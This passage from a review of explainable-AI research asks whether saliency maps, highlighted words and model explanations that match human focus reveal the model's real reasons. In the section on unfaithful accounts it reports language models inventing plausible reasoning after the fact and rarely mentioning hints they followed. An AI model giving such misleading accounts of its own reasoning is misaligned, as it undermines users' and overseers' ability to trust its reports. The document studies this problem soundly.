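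For short English film reviews, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. It was lower for long news articles in which the models looked for signs of forced labour, and it varied by sign. Kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.48 for excessive overtime, which has obvious keywords such as "hours", and from 0.12 to 0.17 for abuse of a worker's vulnerability, which may only be implied.

Agreement was also low for texts that supported or contradicted claims about climate change. Gemma 3 reached 0.24 and the other models 0.12 to 0.18. But the three human annotators agreed with one another at only 0.36, so Gemma's score was about two-thirds of the human level. The comparison is rough because only the models' figures use the annotators' combined marks.

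Brandl and Eberle also hid the named words to see whether the models' answers depended on them. Hiding the most influential words a model had named lowered its confidence at least as much as hiding the most influential words people had selected. But Brandl and Eberle found the most influential words by trying them out, and hiding the named words in random order had a weaker effect. The test shows that the models' lists contained words that mattered, but not that the models could identify which ones.

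Attribution methods gave different results again, often highlighting the marker at the start of the input or the name of a news agency. In the articles about forced labour, people tended to select narrative words, such as "victims" or "children", while the models selected more facts, figures and names of organisations.

An older study, *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023), compared people's marks with what influenced the models, without asking the models for reasons. Two programmers marked the words they considered important in 1,138 short descriptions of Python programs to write. Their agreement on the first 20 descriptions had a kappa of 0.68. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on four kinds of important word: data types, operations, conditions and properties. Kappa rose slightly, to 0.72 and 0.73 in the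 two sets of tasks. On average, they marked 7 of the 30 words in a description.

Kou and colleagues tested GPT-4 and five much smaller models. Their main method was to replace each word with another plausible one and measure how much the resulting program changed. Agreement with the programmers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was below 0.3 for every model. GPT-4 agreed with them least, although it solved 67 per cent of the tasks and the next best model solved 24 per cent. The researchers suggest that very large models may have developed a way of reasoning that differs from that of programmers.

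Their own data give a reason for doubt. For the ten most influential words, GPT-4 has the lowest score of the six models with the replacement method (0.17) but the highest with SHAP (0.20). CodeParrot has the highest score with any method (0.48), yet it solved fewer than 4 per cent of the tasks. A model can evidently respond to the words programmers consider important and still be unable to write the program.

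Kou and colleagues also showed 22 programmers highlighted task descriptions produced by three methods. The programmers preferred SHAP's highlights, but 14 said they did not trust the model. Some asked for richer explanations, such as which part of the description led to which part of the code.

### Highlighted words or written reasons

People who read online reviews had a similar complaint about highlighted words. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) first asked ten people to judge reviews while thinking aloud. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently and agreed on a list of themes. The participants distrusted reviews that were very long, contradicted themselves or kept urging them to buy, and they trusted reviews that mentioned both good and bad points. Few of these reasons depend on single words; a contradiction,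 for instance, involves two statements.

The team then had ChatGPT classify reviews as real or fake and explain its verdicts using these themes. In an online survey, 166 people each looked at six reviews and compared the written explanations with highlighted words from an existing fake-review detector. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (writing much better), the written explanations averaged 1.31 for ease of understanding and 1.22 for trust.

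In their comments, most participants criticized the highlighting as confusing or arbitrary, because it showed which words mattered but not why. One wanted "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". Others asked for fewer highlights, or for a short text combined with a few highlighted words. A few liked the highlighting because it was quick to read. Participants also criticized the written explanations, mainly for being too long and repetitive.

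These results don't show that sentences are better than highlights in general. The two kinds of explanation came from different systems, and only the written ones used the reasons found in the interviews. Highlights chosen to show a contradiction might have done much better. Some of the six ratings were also almost interchangeable, so together they provide less evidence than six independent measures would. Ratings of satisfaction and ease of understanding, for example, had a correlation of 0.99.

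Naveed and colleagues did not test whether the written explanations were faithful. They instructed ChatGPT to explain its verdict with cues that people use. In a second prompt, which included this explanation but not the review, they asked for a "convincing, trustworthy" version in simple language. The result was bound to sound like a person's reasons, whatever had led to the verdict. They recognise this problem and argue that an explanation should be accountable to both the system's decision and the evidence in the review.

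### Why a fluent account can be unfaithful

Language models learn to explain from human explanations, and further training rewards explanations that people approve of. Neither process checks the explanation against the computation that produced the answer, as *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) points out. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that, in some cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku received an answer and made up plausible reasoning that led to it. The model's account of how it adds 36 and 59 is a milder example.

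Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not be a reliable account of how the model reached its answer, even though, unlike an explanation written afterwards, it can influence that answer. One test is to add a hint to the question, such as "an expert thinks the answer is B", and check whether models that follow the hint mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and co-workers (not the maze researchers) that reasoning models mentioned the hints they followed less than 20 per cent of the time.

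Even when a chain of thought does affect the answer, readers can't easily tell which parts matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step as

importance = P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing before it).

They estimated both probabilities by having the model continue from that point 50 times. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark changed nothing, but the second, in nearly the same words, led it to a wrong sign and raised the probability of its final answer from 52 to 94 per cent. Language models given such texts and asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. The reasoning came from small Qwen3 models working on mathematics, so the numbers may not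 apply to larger models or other tasks.

A chain of thought has more influence on the answer when the problem is hard. Du and colleagues found that nearly every answer to a difficult competition problem contained at least one step that changed the likely outcome, while answers to easy school problems often contained none. If a model can solve an easy puzzle without writing anything down, its written reasoning may not affect its answer. This is a concern for ConceptARC and the small grids, which researchers chose because people find them easy.

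A correct answer doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between correctness and faithfulness across datasets and models. Comparing only the reasons given for correct answers, as Brandl and Eberle did, may therefore not filter out the unfaithful ones.

Researchers can test a stated reason by changing either the reasoning or the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests replacing a step with its opposite; if the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant to it. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models consistent with themselves, describes a test that changes the problem. If a model says that a factor was decisive, researchers alter that factor and check whether the answer changes as the model's reasoning implies. In the invented grid, they would remove the obstacle at (6,1) and ask again. If the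 model still called the corner unreachable, it did not rely on the barrier it described.

Beger and colleagues made a weaker check by comparing each stated rule with the grid the model had produced. The two matched in more than 90 per cent of cases, so the rules describe the answers well, but a rule invented afterwards to fit the grid would also pass. A stronger test would use a new grid on which the stated rule and the intended one give different results. For Gemini's rule about size and colour numbers, researchers could make the top and bottom objects the largest in the grid. If Gemini then removed the two smallest objects, it would be following its stated rule, but if it removed the top and bottom ones, it would have understood the puzzle better than its explanation suggested.

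## What agreement shows about the machine's own reasons

When a network's attribution map covers the part of a photograph that people marked, the overlap alone does not show that the network recognised the picture for the reason people would give. That conclusion depends on three assumptions that an overlap score does not test. The map must correctly show what influenced the network, the marks must correctly show what people rely on, and the network must use the marked part the way people do.

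Suppose someone trains a network to classify grids like the invented one as solvable or unsolvable. It classifies that grid as unsolvable, and its map highlights the four sealing obstacles, as Person A did. The network may have learned that a closed barrier cuts cells off, or only that grids with several obstacles near the bottom-left corner were usually unsolvable in its training data. The map could look the same in both cases.

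### Why marks disagree

Müller and colleagues list three possible causes of low agreement, all of which occur. The network may use unsuitable parts of the image, the attribution method may misreport which parts the network used, or people may be mistaken about which parts matter.

Networks that learn the scenery along with the animal can fail to recognise cows on a beach, or find sheep on empty green hills. Müller and colleagues mention these cases in their comparison of gaze and drawing, along with maps that highlighted fingers or lips when a network classified skin diseases. In these cases, a low overlap score correctly indicates a problem. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) supports the same reading without using maps. It compared mistakes on distorted images and found that people's mistakes were closer to other people's than to those of almost any model.

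An attribution method can also make a network look stranger than it is. Müller and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Liu and co-workers compared people's gaze maps with maps from four attribution methods. The gaze maps showed more accurately what the network relied on, although the people knew nothing about the network. The network had apparently used much the same areas as the people did, but the attribution methods failed to show this. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) likewise notes that when an explanation looks unreasonable, the fault may lie in the model or in the method that explains it.

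The quality of people's marks varies from poor to very good. The crowd workers who ranked pieces of a kimono left out the faces and hands that helped others recognise it. But in another experiment that Müller and colleagues describe, Rong and co-workers tracked people's gaze as they told apart two similar species of bird. The gaze maps picked out the distinguishing feature more precisely than the attribution maps did. A network also needed less of the image to classify it well when the visible part was chosen using people's gaze.

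The grid study adds to the list the possibility that neither explanation is wrong. In Reachability instance 10, the program and the participants singled out different areas, each of which was sufficient. A photograph can also contain several good reasons for the same answer, since a desk or a computer screen alone may be enough to identify an office.

### Why marks agree

High agreement is just as ambiguous.

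| Why a network's map matches people's marks | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The network and people rely on the same details in the same way | Changing those details changes both their answers |
| The attribution method favours conspicuous objects, whatever the network does | The map stays the same when the network's weights are scrambled |
| Only one region could reasonably be chosen | A crude rule, such as "mark the middle", scores as well |
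| Someone trained the network to match people's marks | The map looks human, but the network's behaviour has not become more human |

How much a match is worth depends on how often it would occur without shared reasons. In the form of Bayes' rule,

odds of shared reasons after a match = odds before × P(match if reasons are shared) ÷ P(match if they are not).

In an example with made-up numbers, a photograph shows one large lighthouse against an empty sky. The machine's map would match people's marks 90 per cent of the time if the machine and people shared reasons, and 80 per cent of the time if they did not, because there is little else to highlight. Someone who thought shared reasons 50 per cent likely should move to only 53 per cent after seeing a match. If a match without shared reasons happened only 10 per cent of the time, the same person should move to 90 per cent.

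As in the lighthouse example, the problems in real studies often leave few places to mark. In the comparison of gaze and drawing, people's outlines agreed best with the network on photographs of one main object. The sealed areas in the TU Wien team's Reachability grids also limited where marks could go.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether an attribution map depends on the network it is supposed to explain. The first replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects it should change. The second trains a network on shuffled labels. This network can memorise the labels of its training images but does no better than guessing on new ones, so its map should differ from that of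 a network trained on the true labels.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible in its map after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, but the areas marked as counting for or against the answer soon bore no relation to those in the original map. Adebayo and colleagues explain that this method multiplies the network's sensitivity by the image, so the image's outline stays visible in the map.

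They also ran an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained network. Its output looked strikingly like the maps that had failed. People often mark the outline of the main object, so a method that traces outlines could match their marks well even if the network had learned nothing. Grad-CAM, which Müller and colleagues used, passed both tests, so outline tracing is unlikely to explain their results for lighthouses.

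Later work has made the tests look less decisive. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradients unaltered respond to scrambled weights, but that the outcome of one comparison depended on how the weights were scrambled. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the images. The researchers used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these pictures. It highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

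So a method that fails the original test may still be useful. But the result doesn't help someone comparing maps with people's marks on ordinary photographs. If the maps for a trained and a random network look the same on those photographs, their overlap with people's marks can't show what the trained network learned.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of network and found that the maps changed a great deal when the weights were random. It concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test cannot establish this, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still rank the regions wrongly.

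### More accurate networks and human focus

If accurate recognition required human-like focus, agreement should rise as networks improve. For image networks it rose and then fell.

The main evidence comes from ClickMe, an online game in which a player uncovers the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising an object, while a network tries to name the object from those parts. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared maps of the parts players uncovered with gradient maps from 84 networks. The researchers divided each correlation by 0.66, the average correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players, so a score of 100 per cent would mean that a network's maps agreed with the players' maps as closely as the two halves agreed with each other.

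| Network | Photographs classified correctly | Agreement with players, as a share of the human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet33 | 63% | 22% |
| DenseNet121 (closest to people) | not the highest | 38% |
| ConvNext (most accurate) | 85.8% | 22% |

Before the division, the correlations are only about 0.25 for DenseNet121 and 0.15 for the other two. Fel and colleagues also tested the average of all the players' maps, which is brightest in the middle, by using it for every photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched the players' maps better than this average did. For the other 42, a shared emphasis on the centre could account for all the agreement.

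The fall in agreement might have come from the attribution method, since the team used the same one for every network and it may suit newer designs less well. A second experiment makes this less likely. The team showed 199 people photographs with between 1 and 100 per cent of the important pixels visible, and gave them about half a second to say whether there was an animal. The team then gave the networks the same pictures and compared how fast accuracy rose as more pixels appeared. Again, the more accurate networks tended to be less like people, and this result does not depend on any map of the networks. The experiment also addresses a gap in map comparisons, since, as Fel and colleagues point out, two observers may consider the same regions important and still use them differently.

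Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the same turning point with a broader collection of networks. Agreement with the ClickMe maps peaked with a ResNet50 trained to resist images designed to fool it, and dropped steeply in more accurate networks. The ResNet50 accounted for about half of the variance in the human maps, but this figure is not comparable with the 38 per cent because the measures differ. The networks' ability to predict the activity of nerve cells in monkeys' visual cortex also rose until networks classified about 70 per cent of photographs correctly, and then declined.

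Linsley and colleagues note that some accurate networks rely on features such as watermarks and backgrounds. They allow that such strategies may be valuable elsewhere, such as in biomedical image analysis. Fel and colleagues think the networks are at least as likely to be exploiting shortcuts in the photograph collection. Either way, a correct answer is weak evidence that a network based it on the reasons a human would give.

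Newer results suggest that agreement depends on the training goal as well as on accuracy. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept the network design and the data fixed and varied only the mixture of two goals, naming what is in an image and modelling what images look like in general. Agreement with the ClickMe maps was highest when training combined both goals. All three of these studies use ClickMe and have Thomas Serre as an author, so they are not fully independent. Repeating the comparison with human maps from another source would be useful.

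A machine's map can also agree closely with people's while taking little account of the task. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four captioning models on the same data. Each combined an image-processing design (CNN or ViT) with a text-producing design (LSTM or Transformer). The models and 49 people did one of two tasks with 200 photographs, either describing the whole scene or saying what a person in it was paying attention to. The maps here show the models' internal attention weights.

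| | Share of human ceiling, describing the scene | Share of human ceiling, saying what a person attends to | Similarity of maps between the two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 89.0% | 88.8% | 0.75 |
| ViT and LSTM | 82.5% | 81.3% | 0.77 |
| CNN and Transformer | 60.3% | 73.8% | 0.34 |
| ViT and Transformer | 46.8% | 56.6% | 0.35 |
| People | | | 0.66 |

The LSTM models came closest to where people looked, but their maps were diffuse and changed little when the task changed. Part of their high score may therefore come from covering the places people look at whatever they are asked. The similarity of people's maps across tasks was measured between two separate groups, so it would be below 1 even if the task made no difference. The LSTM models' higher similarity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that they respond less to the task than people do. The Transformer models changed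 their maps more than people did. They also scored lower than the LSTM models, even though the researchers used whichever of each Transformer's 32 attention maps matched people best.

### Agreement produced by training

Researchers can raise agreement by penalising a network during training whenever its map differs from the human one. When Fel and colleagues did this with the ClickMe maps, one network's agreement rose from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent of the human ceiling, and the network also became more accurate.

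The network also became more like people in the experiment with partly visible animals, which the training had not targeted. This suggests that the change was not just cosmetic. Linsley and colleagues report that networks trained this way also react more like people to images designed to fool networks, and are better at predicting the activity of the monkeys' nerve cells. These results are the best evidence here that agreement can go along with shared reasons, and they come from the networks' behaviour rather than from the maps.

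*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) trained one network on people's gaze maps and, as a control, another on the same maps assigned to the wrong images. The first network came closer to people on all five measures, so it had learned something about particular images and not merely that people look at the middle. The improvement was largest for images on which people disagreed most, where a match is hardest to interpret as a shared human reason.

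Training for agreement can also hide the real reason. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* gives an invented example, a film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." One part of a model selects words, and a second part judges the review from those words alone. The first part has learned to select words as people do, but also that reviews mentioning Iran tend to be negative. It therefore classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", but gives the second part "disappointed", the word a person would choose. If the review were about Hawaii, the model would judge it positive.

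Jacovi and Goldberg, who wrote that paper, also tested whether the positions of highlighted words alone could reveal a model's verdict. They trained a separate program to guess the verdicts from those positions, without showing it the text. For one model and a set of film reviews, the program was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This does not prove that the model itself used the positions, but nothing in its design prevented it from doing so.

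### Whether explanations should look human

Because of these problems, researchers disagree about whether plausibility should be a goal at all. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review in which plausibility was the most common criterion, used by 68 of the 181 papers that measured the quality of their explanations.

Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to keep plausibility out of any test of faithfulness. A user needs to understand a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones, and a human explanation of the right answer can't be used to check what led the model to a wrong one. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and wrongly believes that the reasons shown are the model's own. In their later paper they call pursuing plausibility an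 ethical issue, because the person asking for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded of it.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic* advises against using plausibility to evaluate or improve explanation methods, even when the explanations are reasonably faithful. It argues that several explanations of one decision can be about equally faithful, and that a developer who picks the method with the most human-looking ones will also get convincing explanations for the model's mistakes. The paper also distinguishes between changing the model and changing the method. If plausibility scores rise after a change to the model alone, the model may have learned more human-like features, whereas a rise after a change to the method alone reflects better presentation of the same model.

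*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds that these scores can be low for good explanations. If a model classifies animals by the texture of their coats, a map that correctly shows this will score badly if people marked the heads.

Those who defend plausibility mostly value it for purposes other than revealing the machine's own reasons. *Unifying VXAI* keeps it as a requirement because it makes explanations easier to interpret and accept. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users never asked how the algorithm worked and argues for explanations that make sense in their context. However, experts it quotes warned that a false explanation could be fatal in medicine. According to *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), some researchers think an approximate explanation can be enough for a particular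 user and task.

The most careful defence concerns people who have to check a decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* proposes judging a language model's explanation as an argument, on its merits. A model could list the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor, who can compare the list with the patient's records. Whether the list describes the model's own processing matters less here, because the doctor is not relying on the model's verdict. But the paper also holds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that faithfulness has to come first when people use an explanation to understand the model.

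The critics leave some room for this use. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic* would accept plausibility as a useful step if explanations looked convincing when the decision was right and unconvincing when it was wrong, because a person could then use them to catch errors. However, the system Jacovi and Goldberg imagined also meets this condition, and its highlights are random ones that merely look better when its answer is right. The defenders may well be right that plausible explanations help people check decisions, but their argument does not support the inference that a machine shares people's reasons when its explanations agree with theirs.

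### A proof and an estimate

The dispute is mainly about learned models, and the TU Wien program avoids much of it. The simplified grid that mDASPAR displays itself proves that the puzzle is unsolvable, so there is no separate attribution method that could misreport the reasons for the verdict. The region also cannot be unsuitable, because it is enough for the proof.

A learned model produces no such proof. Its attribution map is only an estimate that depends on the assumptions of the method used to produce it.

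If Person A's mark matches the solver's region, that region contains enough to settle the question, but if it matches a network's map, the region may be neither enough for the network nor what influenced it most. The solver's proof still does not show that every cell in the region is needed, that no other region would do, or how the participants reasoned.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest a procedure that brings learned text models a little closer to the solver. The model first judges the full text, then a second component selects a highlight. The procedure accepts the highlight only if the model gives the same verdict from those words alone. This guarantees that the highlight supports the verdict, but not that it includes everything that influenced the verdict. In the film review, "disappointed" would pass if it alone produced a negative verdict, even though "Iran" had more influence on the model's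 judgment of the full text. The check also covers only one way of hiding the other words, whereas the solver's proof covers every arrangement of obstacles inside the merged blocks.

### Evidence that would support the inference

Before researchers can infer shared reasons from matching marks, they need an attribution method that works where the answer is known. The pictures with a digit and a shape are a good way to test this, because the network's training determines which object its map should highlight. Researchers can then apply the method to problems where the rival readings predict different marks, such as a photograph with its defining object near the edge and something more conspicuous in the middle. If the machine's marks match the human ones there better than a central blob or an outline would, that is much stronger evidence of shared reasons than agreement on a lone lighthouse.

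The next step is to change the details that appear in both the machine's and people's explanations. A sufficiency test shows whether those details are enough, but researchers also need to test changes that leave the region in place but break the relation within it.

| Change to the invented grid | Answer if the network relies on the barrier | Answer if it relies on obstacles near that corner |
|---|---|---|
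| Remove the obstacle at (6,1) | Solvable | Probably still unsolvable |
| Move the whole barrier to the top-right corner, sealing it | Unsolvable | Probably solvable |
| Remove the obstacle at (2,5) | Unsolvable | Unsolvable |

The last change is a control, since it should make no difference to either network. If a network's answers matched the barrier's on many new grids, the network would be using the barrier or something that behaves just like it on such grids. The result would hold only for that network, because another one trained from a different random start may have learned something else.

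Comparing mistakes provides a further check. If people and the network rely on the same details, they should tend to fail on the same hard or distorted items more often than expected by chance, given their overall error rates. This comparison does not use an attribution map, so a faulty map cannot affect the result.

Participants should see the altered grids too. If some of them still call the grid unsolvable after (6,1) is removed, the barrier was not their reason either, even if they marked it.

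## Whether explanations that match human focus help people

How closely an explanation matches human focus is a poor guide to how much it helps people. Researchers have tested how well explanations help people learn the rule behind a decision, check whether the machine's answer is right, and predict what the machine will do next. An explanation that picks out what a person would pick out could still be useful, even if it reveals little about how the machine works.

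### Explanations without the irrelevant details

The flower example drops the spiky leaves from the rule and merges two habitats into "water or mud". Saribatur and colleagues write their test for such a simplification as an equation. Let P be the rules, F the facts of one case, AS the answer sets that the solver finds, and m the simplification. The details that m removes or merges are irrelevant, relative to a list χ of cases, if

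m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F)), for every F in χ.

The left side solves the case and then simplifies the answer, while the right side simplifies the case and then solves it with the shortened rules. For the small-headed flower growing in mud, solving first adds the conclusion "needs water", and simplifying then leaves "water or mud", "small head" and "needs water". Simplifying first leaves "water or mud" and "small head", and applying the shortened rules then adds "needs water", so both sides give the same result.

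These explanations use a calculation to identify irrelevant details, and nobody asked people which details they would have kept. Experiments with these explanations therefore test only indirectly whether matching human focus helps.

In *Towards Observing the Effect of Abstraction on Understandability of Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and colleagues report a 2025 pilot with 71 students of psychology or computer science. The students learned to recognise dangerous flowers, mushrooms and cacti, each described by six attributes. For each kind, they saw two dangerous examples with an explanation. They then classified six new examples, three of them dangerous, without an explanation and rated their confidence. One group received full explanations, while the other three received explanations with irrelevant details removed, clustered, or both.

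Neither change had a measurable effect. In the table, F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, and p is the probability of a result at least this strong if the explanations made no difference.

| Pilot, 71 students | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | F = 1.30, p = 0.26 | F = 0.29, p = 0.59 |
| Removal | F = 0.74, p = 0.39 | F = 0.08, p = 0.78 |
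| Interaction of the two | F = 0.24, p = 0.63 | F = 0.20, p = 0.66 |

The team suspected that the word "dangerous" distorted the answers, since students may have called a plant dangerous just to be safe. The full explanations may also have been easy enough already.

The 2026 experiment used harmless labels instead. Flowers could have a scent, cacti could grow slowly and mushrooms could be "tolerant". Saribatur and colleagues recruited participants online and also measured how long they took to answer. The paper reports 99 participants, but its four groups add up to 97. Nineteen people received full explanations, 19 clustered ones, 15 ones with details removed, and 44 ones with both changes.

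| | Overall test | Significant differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | F = 2.72, p = 0.049 | Clustering better than full (T = 2.75, p = 0.009); both changes better than full (T = 2.52, p = 0.016) |
| Answer time | F = 6.41, p = 0.001 | Both changes faster than full (T = −3.23, p = 0.018); both changes faster than clustering alone (T = 3.25, p = 0.017) |
| Confidence | F = 1.58, p = 0.19 | None |

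Saribatur and her co-authors conclude that clustering improves understanding and removal reduces effort. The evidence on accuracy is fragile, because the overall test only just reaches significance and the pilot showed no similar effect. The four groups form six pairs, and a common correction for testing all six would require a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 6 = 0.0083. The two published p-values for accuracy seem to be uncorrected, and neither is that low. The test used for answer times already corrects for multiple comparisons.

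If the gain in accuracy is real, it may have come from clustered explanations giving participants more of the rule, rather than from their simplicity. The full explanation of a scented flower growing in water includes only water. A participant who later sees a flower growing in mud has to guess whether mud also counts, unless the other example grew in mud. The clustered explanation includes "water or mud", so the participant doesn't have to guess.

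The data only partly support the conclusion about removal. Both significant differences in speed involve the group that received both changes, and the paper reports no significant difference between removal alone and the full explanation. Removal does seem to save time when an explanation is already clustered, because the group with both changes was faster than the group with clustering alone. It is unknown whether removal saves time by itself. With 15 people in one group and 19 in the other, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation.

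The conditions also favoured the shortened explanations. The list χ included the plants that participants had to classify later, so the removed details could not matter in the test. Outside an experiment, nobody has a complete list of future cases. Someone who had learned the shortened flower rule would wrongly expect a smooth-leaved flower to have a scent.

Participants did not seem to notice any benefit. All four groups rated the explanations equally useful, so a survey of opinions would not have shown any differences there were.

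### Comparing the machine's map with one's own

People looking at an attribution map usually want to know what the machine decided or whether it was right, rather than to learn a rule. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people first assume the machine will decide as they would. People then compare its map with the one they would have drawn for each possible answer. The more closely the two maps match, the more they believe the machine gave that answer.

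The theory uses Bayes' rule. For an answer c,

belief in c after seeing the map ∝ belief in c before × exp(−λ(1 − s)),

where s is the similarity between the machine's map and the one a person would draw for c, and λ sets how quickly belief falls as the maps diverge. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a viewer is 70 per cent sure that a network called a picture "toaster" and gives "quill" 30 per cent. The network's map has a similarity of 0.3 to the viewer's drawing for a toaster and 0.8 to the drawing for a quill. With λ = 4, the map favours the quill by a factor of e^(4 × 0.5) = 7.4, which raises the viewer's belief in "quill" from 30 to 76 per cent.

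To test the theory, the researchers showed participants blurred versions of 89 photographs and asked them to outline the important regions. One group of 65 did this for the correct label, and another group of 72 for a wrong one. The researchers then averaged the outlines to make the human maps. These maps are tidier than any one person's drawing, partly because the researchers excluded people whose outlines differed too much from the rest. In the group with correct labels, they excluded 95 of 160 people.

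Different participants then guessed which of two labels the network ResNet-50 had given each photograph. Of these, 41 saw only the photograph and 46 also saw an attribution map. Without a map, participants expected the correct label 73 per cent of the time, as they would if they assumed the network would label the photographs as they did. The theory's predictions for individual photographs had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the guesses of people who saw the maps. Some of this correlation comes from the starting beliefs, which Yang and colleagues took from the group without maps. But a version of the theory without the maps predicted the guesses significantly worse.

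The maps improved people's guesses by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and worsened them by about 3 when it was right. On 33 of the 89 photographs, guesses were worse with the map than without it. The overall result looks good partly because the network was wrong on 59 of the photographs. If the network had been right three times out of four, the same effects would almost cancel out, leaving a gain of 0.25 × 14 − 0.75 × 3 = 1.25 points.

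The theory implies that a map resembling people's own may lead them to assume that the machine thinks as they do. Suppose a network classifies a lighthouse as a windmill, and the map highlights the tower. People would outline the tower to explain either label, so the map is about equally similar to both drawings and doesn't help viewers infer which label the network chose. They therefore keep their initial expectation that it chose "lighthouse". A map is much better at revealing a mistake when it highlights something odd, such as the sky. Training a network to produce human-looking maps could therefore remove a useful warning, unless the training also removes the mistakes.

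### Overlap scores and people's performance

If matching human focus makes maps useful, people should perform better with maps that have higher overlap scores. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 people recruited online. Each participant saw photographs, along with the label a network had chosen for each and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some participants also saw an attribution map produced by Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the parts of the image that best support the network's answer. Others saw an outline of the most conspicuous object, drawn by a program that did not use the network, or three similar photographs from the network's training data.

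| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct decisions, everyday photographs | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Outline of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

For everyday photographs, the differences between the three kinds of map were not significant, although one contained no information about the network. For dog breeds, which most people know less well, participants did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation than with no map.

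The network was wrong on two-thirds of these photographs, and half of those errors occurred because the researchers had altered the image to fool it. The maps look more helpful when the results cover only unaltered everyday photographs and are weighted by how often the network gets each kind right or wrong. The network alone was then right about 80.8 per cent of the time, participants who saw its confidence reached 84.8 per cent, and those who also saw a map reached up to 88.8 per cent. But participants who saw the object outline also did better than the network alone, so people may have benefited simply from having the main object pointed out.

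Nguyen and colleagues then scored the attribution maps against boxes people had drawn around the objects. They checked whether a map's brightest point lay inside the box, calculated the IoU, and counted how often the IoU exceeded 0.5. All three scores correlated poorly with how well participants performed.

A box around a whole dog is a crude record of human focus, so more precise marks might predict performance better. The team could score only the photographs that the network had classified correctly, because each box marks the object named by the true label. The result therefore does not show the effect of a matching map when the network is wrong, the case where the theory of Yang and colleagues predicts the most trouble.

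Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviews 68 user studies of attribution maps for images. Of the 47 that included a comparison without maps, 55 per cent found a benefit, 70 per cent found no effect and 30 per cent found harm. The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because a study can find different effects under different conditions. They are also rough, since only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

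Maps helped most when people had to find out something about the machine, especially whether it had a bug or a bias. But in one study, maps did not always help people tell whether the machine had relied on the picture or its caption. Maps rarely helped people classify images themselves, except in teaching, where maps shown as feedback helped people learn to tell similar categories apart. Maps also failed to help people predict which of two similar fox species a network would choose. The maps for right and wrong answers looked almost identical.

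Several of the reviewed studies varied how well the maps matched human focus, for example by shifting the highlights to areas people consider irrelevant, and found that this did surprisingly little harm. In one study, people estimated the ages of faces just as accurately with distorted maps as with normal ones. Well-placed maps could also make people agree with the machine whether it was right or wrong. Müller also describes doctors who diagnosed disease in healthy patients after seeing maps that highlighted parts of the patients' scans. In these studies, matching human focus affected people's agreement with the machine more than their accuracy.

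### Predicting a language model from its explanations

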